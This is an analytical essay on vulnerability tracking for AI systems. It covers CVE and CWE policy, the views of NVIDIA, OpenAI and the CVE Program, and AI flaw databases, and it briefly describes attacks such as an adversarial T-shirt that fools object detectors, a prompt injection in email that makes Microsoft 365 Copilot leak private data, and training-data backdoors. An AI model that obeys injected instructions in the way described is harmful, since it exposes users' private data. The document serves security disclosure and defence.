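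The CVE rules of the time seemed to favour an ID for the flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm, had set a precedent by receiving its own CVE ID. The rules also called for a single shared ID when nobody can use a design securely. By contrast, programmers can safely handle the known errors in computer arithmetic with decimals, so each program that gets this wrong needs its own ID. Nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent, so one ID would have covered all such classifiers.

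The ID would have achieved little in practice, though. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could fix the flaw. There was no list of products that used gradient descent, and scanners couldn't detect it. When the researchers tried to score the flaw with CVSS, they got the maximum of 10 because the worst case included a car crash. An app that sorts holiday photos would have received the same score. Many organisations also require prompt fixes for every vulnerability with a CVE ID, which would have been impossible here. Several CERT/CC analysts thought the flaw belonged in a list of general weaknesses instead, and the paper left the question open.

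A trained model is a better candidate because it is a definite thing with a version and may stay in use for years. The researchers' example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. They called the imaginary record "CVE-tee". Because it covered particular models and a particular threat, its advice could be specific. A site that used the detectors to spot intruders could require everyone to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern.

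But every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would have come with open CVE IDs and no known fix. Other people had rebuilt and retrained the two detectors many times, so it wasn't clear which copies should share an ID. Researchers who saw an ID as discrediting might have stopped sharing their models.

A flaw in one trained model may already have had a CVE ID by then. CVE-2019-8760 concerned Apple's Face ID, which would unlock a phone for a 3D model made to look like its owner. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 13 by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The record worked because Apple owned the product, released it in numbered versions and could retrain the model. Gradient descent has no owner or versions, and many copies of the object detectors had no owner who would repair them.

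### The dispute over IDs for models

The CVE Program's own position has developed slowly. Its AI working group ran a survey on when to assign IDs, which had "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). The group published guidance as a blog post on 18 February 2025 and asked CNAs and other AI groups for comments (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). By October it had drafted a fuller playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. That month's minutes summarise the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

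In *No CVE, no problem?*, Yonatan Keller of the security company Zafran describes one of the group's early conclusions: a prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally wouldn't qualify for an ID, while one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could. The decision then depends on what the attack achieves, which is easier to judge than whether the model or the application is at fault.

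NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a firmer line. A file of weights does nothing until a program loads it, and the company argues that the real vulnerabilities are in that program or in the application around it. It compares an attack on a model to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies with the application that let a stranger query it. NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model an ID:

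- Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that breaks a security guarantee?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. It allows one possible exception, for a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, because the poisoned weights are a particular file that people can identify and replace. Even then, it thinks checking where a model came from would often be a better remedy.

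This argument works well for general classes of attack. An ID that meant "language models can be jailbroken" would be no more useful than one for gradient descent. The argument works less well when a developer has trained a newer model to resist an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, resists most prompt injections of a kind that nearly always worked on GPT-5.1. A customer who has pinned the older model has a largely version-specific problem and could mostly fix it by switching. An ID would help that customer, which is what NVIDIA's second question is about. However, the record would be hard to fill in, because a version of a program is normally either affected or not, and Sol is partly affected.

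Others think AI needs no separate system because AI systems are software. Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring made this case for CISA in 2023 in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* calls CISA's suggestion of a CVE-like system for models "a pretty bad recommendation", because CVE already produces a lot of noise and models don't behave the same way every time. The second objection isn't decisive, because CNAs already give IDs to some software vulnerabilities that can't be exploited reliably. For example, an exploit for a race condition, which depends on two events happening in the wrong order, may fail many times before it works.

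At the other extreme, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* places poisoned data and deceptive inputs outside CVE's scope and calls for new ways to share information about them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a separate series of "hazard" IDs for safety flaws. Ideally a central body would issue them, but until one exists each developer would number its own. The paper acknowledges that this could produce overlapping IDs and confusion. Each developer would also decide whether to record flaws in its own models, even though it has the most reason to play them down.

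OpenAI is a CNA, so its policy directly affects which flaws receive CVE IDs. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and directs people to report them elsewhere. It generally assigns IDs to conventional vulnerabilities only if they are in software it distributes, such as an app that users have to update, and not if they are on its own servers.

This policy makes sense if the only purpose of an ID is to tell people to install something. But it keeps most of OpenAI's repairs out of the public record. The two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that the company fixed within one business day would probably get no ID under this policy if they were on its servers. Outsiders know about that fix only because OpenAI chose to write about it. The policy suits ChatGPT better than the API, where customers who have pinned an old model need to act.

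### Three records

CVE-2019-20634 is an early record involving a trained model, in this case the one Proofpoint Email Protection uses to score incoming messages and catch malicious ones. The product revealed these scores, and researchers used them to build an imitation of the model and learn what kinds of email it rated as safe.

The record fits NVIDIA's argument fairly well. It names the product, and Proofpoint could have hidden the scores without changing the model. But anyone who had already built an imitation could have kept using it until Proofpoint changed the model enough to make the imitation useless. The record is also a poor guide for customers because it describes the product as affected "through 2019-09-08", a date rather than a version number. That was the last day of the conference where the researchers presented their work, so it probably shows when the flaw became public,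 not when Proofpoint fixed it.

CVE-2025-32711 describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Aim Security found that a prompt injection in an email could make Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Security reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| May | Microsoft fixes it on its own servers |
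| 11 June | Microsoft publishes the CVE record |

Based on these months, the fix took 90 to 150 days. That is at least as long as Project Zero's deadline and more than twice the 42-day median in its 2026 log, even though Microsoft controlled the servers and no customer had to install anything. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee a fast fix. The CVE record alone would also give the wrong time for the fix, because Microsoft published it 11 to 41 days afterward.

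Under a policy like OpenAI's, this flaw would generally have had no ID. But since 2024 Microsoft has published CVE records for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. The CVE Board has debated such records, which the CVE Program's minutes for January 2025 call "no-action CVEs". They give security teams more records to read, but without this one there might be no official public trace of a serious flaw in a very widely used AI product.

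The Copilot record also meets the working group's reported test, since the attack exposed private data, and it names the application, as NVIDIA would want. But the record doesn't show whether Microsoft changed the model, a filter or the code around them, so companies that have built similar assistants learn little about whether they have the same problem.

A prompt injection in software that customers run themselves can fit easily into the CVE format. GCVE, a European vulnerability database, lists one in GitLab, a platform for developing code, that let an attacker read the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks). Recording it did not require anyone to decide whether the language model itself was vulnerable. The record, CVE-2024-3303, gives the problem a medium score of 6.4 and lists the first safe release in each of three series (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2),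 so GitLab customers can quickly check whether they have the fix.

### How many CVE records involve AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Because there were too many to read by hand, the study used a group of AI agents, with one classifying each record and another criticising the result. The agents sorted the records into three groups, then matched the adversarial ones to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

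| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No connection with AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on | 1.05% | 1,300 |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records were about ordinary bugs, which is consistent with the working group's view of where most problems arise. Adversarial records became more common from 2024. Some categories in NIST's taxonomy had few entries, but this may reflect what people submit to CVE more than what attackers do.

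The figure of 670 is sensitive to small classification errors because the category is so rare. If the agents had wrongly put one ordinary record in 200 into the adversarial group, they would have created about 640 false entries. CVE descriptions are often only a sentence or two long, which makes such mistakes more likely. Maugeri recommends that future work add the full advisories.

Other counts are far lower. Fluency Security (2025) found four AI-related records in 2024, all of them prompt injections, and 13 in part of 2025. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVE records related to machine learning. These sources must be counting different things. A bug in TensorFlow, a chatbot plug-in that leaks data and a classifier that misreads an altered picture all involve AI, and the total depends mostly on which of them the researcher includes.

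### AI entries in the list of weaknesses

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a companion list to CVE that describes kinds of mistakes. For example, "buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, and thousands of CVE records can be examples of it. Several CERT/CC analysts wanted to put the gradient descent flaw in CWE. An advantage of CWE is that an entry doesn't require an owner, affected version or fix.

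In 2020, Spring and colleagues found one entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) about attacks on machine learning. Judging by a list of failure modes from Microsoft and Harvard, CWE needed at least ten more. In the April 2026 edition of CWE, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four entries.

| Entry | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system doesn't detect or cope with deliberately altered inputs | A car misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it |
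| CWE-1426 | A program doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | A website runs code from a chatbot without checking it |
| CWE-1427 | A program puts outside material into a prompt without making any instructions in it harmless | A recruiter's model obeys hidden text in a CV |
| CWE-1434 | A generative model runs with unsafe settings | A high temperature makes a medical assistant's answers erratic |

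The list has grown through outside proposals. Robust Intelligence (2024) describes a working group that takes submissions from the community, decides which are in scope and writes them up. The group added CWE-1426 and revised CWE-1039 in July 2024. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, the prompt injection entry began with a June 2024 submission from Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian and also drew on two submissions from 2023.

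None of the four entries covers leaked training data or backdoors, two of the five main kinds of vulnerability in trained models. They mostly describe mistakes in how a program uses a model, such as failing to check its output, which again places the fault in the application. CWE-1427, whose extended description CIRCL reproduces, is an awkward case because the weakness it describes has no complete fix, whereas a programmer can learn how to avoid buffer overflows by reading the entry for them.

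MITRE says it still struggles to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that allow them. For example, prompt injection is something an attacker does, whereas a CWE entry should describe the developer's mistake. Much of the research focuses on attacks. MITRE also says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses common to all kinds of software.

### Databases made for AI

Three public collections cover AI flaws that may never get a CVE ID. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reviews all three as possible sources for security teams. The table compares them with CVE.

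| Collection | What it records | Who maintains it | Affected versions? | Fix dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Vulnerabilities in particular products | CNAs, under the CVE Program's rules | Yes | Optional |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Weaknesses in models and data, including bias and poor performance | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, from contributors' submissions | Not in the entry that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce | Not in that entry |
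| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Harm or near-harm involving an AI system | The Responsible AI Collaborative, whose editors review submissions | Not a core field | Not a core field |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques, with examples | MITRE | No, a technique isn't tied to one product | No |

Suppose a sticker made a car run a stop sign and hit a cyclist. The AI Incident Database would record the collision, the company involved and the person hurt. ATLAS would describe the general technique of altering a physical object to fool a model. AVID could record the weakness in the car's vision model. A CVE record could list the software versions with that weakness, and it is the only one of the four that would help owners find out whether their own cars were safe.

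AVID is the closest equivalent to CVE for models, but it is tiny. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and which rated the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in" differently depending on the country that followed. Somebody had described the flaw on Twitter in March 2022, about three years before the report entered the database. The entry links to the model but doesn't include a version or whether the flaw has been fixed.

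The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them by March 2026. The incidents include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error. Editors can classify each incident by technical cause or kind of harm, but most entries have only the basic fields. The database is therefore better for studying what goes wrong than for finding out whether a developer has fixed the problem.

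Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable of these sources, and think AVID needs more contributors. Longpre and colleagues report in their survey that AVID and the AI Incident Database provide for public disclosure but don't coordinate with other organisations, while ATLAS coordinates but doesn't provide for public disclosure. A researcher who wants both has to file two reports or use a routing system such as FLARE-AI.

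None of the three can supply a median time to repair for trained models, as Project Zero's log can for software. This is harder to fix for hosted models because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, users often can't see which version of an online service they are using. A useful record would therefore need details from the developer, such as the dated model version, the date of each filter change, and the attack success rate before and after, for which CVE records have no standard place.

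### More records and less help with them

Any plan to add AI flaws to CVE has to account for the large number of records already being published. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) published 48,171 records in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 ranged from about 50,000 to 70,135. The number of CNAs grew from about 120 in 2020 to 502 by March 2026.

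These numbers alone are a weak argument against including AI flaws. Spring and colleagues expected IDs for trained models to add no more than several hundred records a year, and 500 would have been about 1% of the total for 2025. But their estimate is old, and it assumes that IDs would be assigned sparingly. Hugging Face now has millions of model repositories, and if every one received an ID for every family of attack that worked on it, CVE would become useless. Assigning an ID only when it would help users find and fix a particular problem, a rule like NVIDIA's second question, would keep the number down.

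Staff time is a more serious constraint. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on 30 July about the effects of AI on finding vulnerabilities. Some participants described backlogs at every stage and at least ten times as many reports as before, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Flaws in models are slow to confirm, so they would add to the workload of staff who already can't keep up.

Records also get less analysis after publication. NIST, which runs the NVD, used to try to enrich every CVE record with a severity score, a weakness type and a machine-readable list of affected products. In April 2026, it stopped trying to do this for every record. It now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and to those in software that the federal government uses or software classed as critical.

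A flaw in a little-known downloaded model is unlikely to qualify, so the CNA would have to supply these details itself. The list of products would be the hardest detail to provide. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and missing identifiers already make it hard to trace a flawed software component to the products that contain it. Tracing a flawed model would be harder still, because most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Without a usable list, a scanner may never match the record to anything, and the CVE ID would have little effect on patching. The loss of NVD severity scores matters less, because CVSS gave misleading results for models.

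The CVE Program wants AI companies to record more vulnerabilities, but mainly those they find in other organizations' products. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign IDs to vulnerabilities they discover. They would have to supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. If a product's supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company could publish a record 72 hours after contacting the supplier, unless another CNA had already published one. The pilot doesn't require AI companies to record flaws in their own models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has become a CNA, and TechInformed reports that its initial scope is narrow.

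For now, Keller advises companies that use AI to keep their own lists of flaws that have no CVE ID, and to label each flaw with shared categories such as those in ATLAS. Keller also advises them to expect that vendors will never patch some of these flaws, and to plan other protections, such as tighter limits on which tools a model can use.
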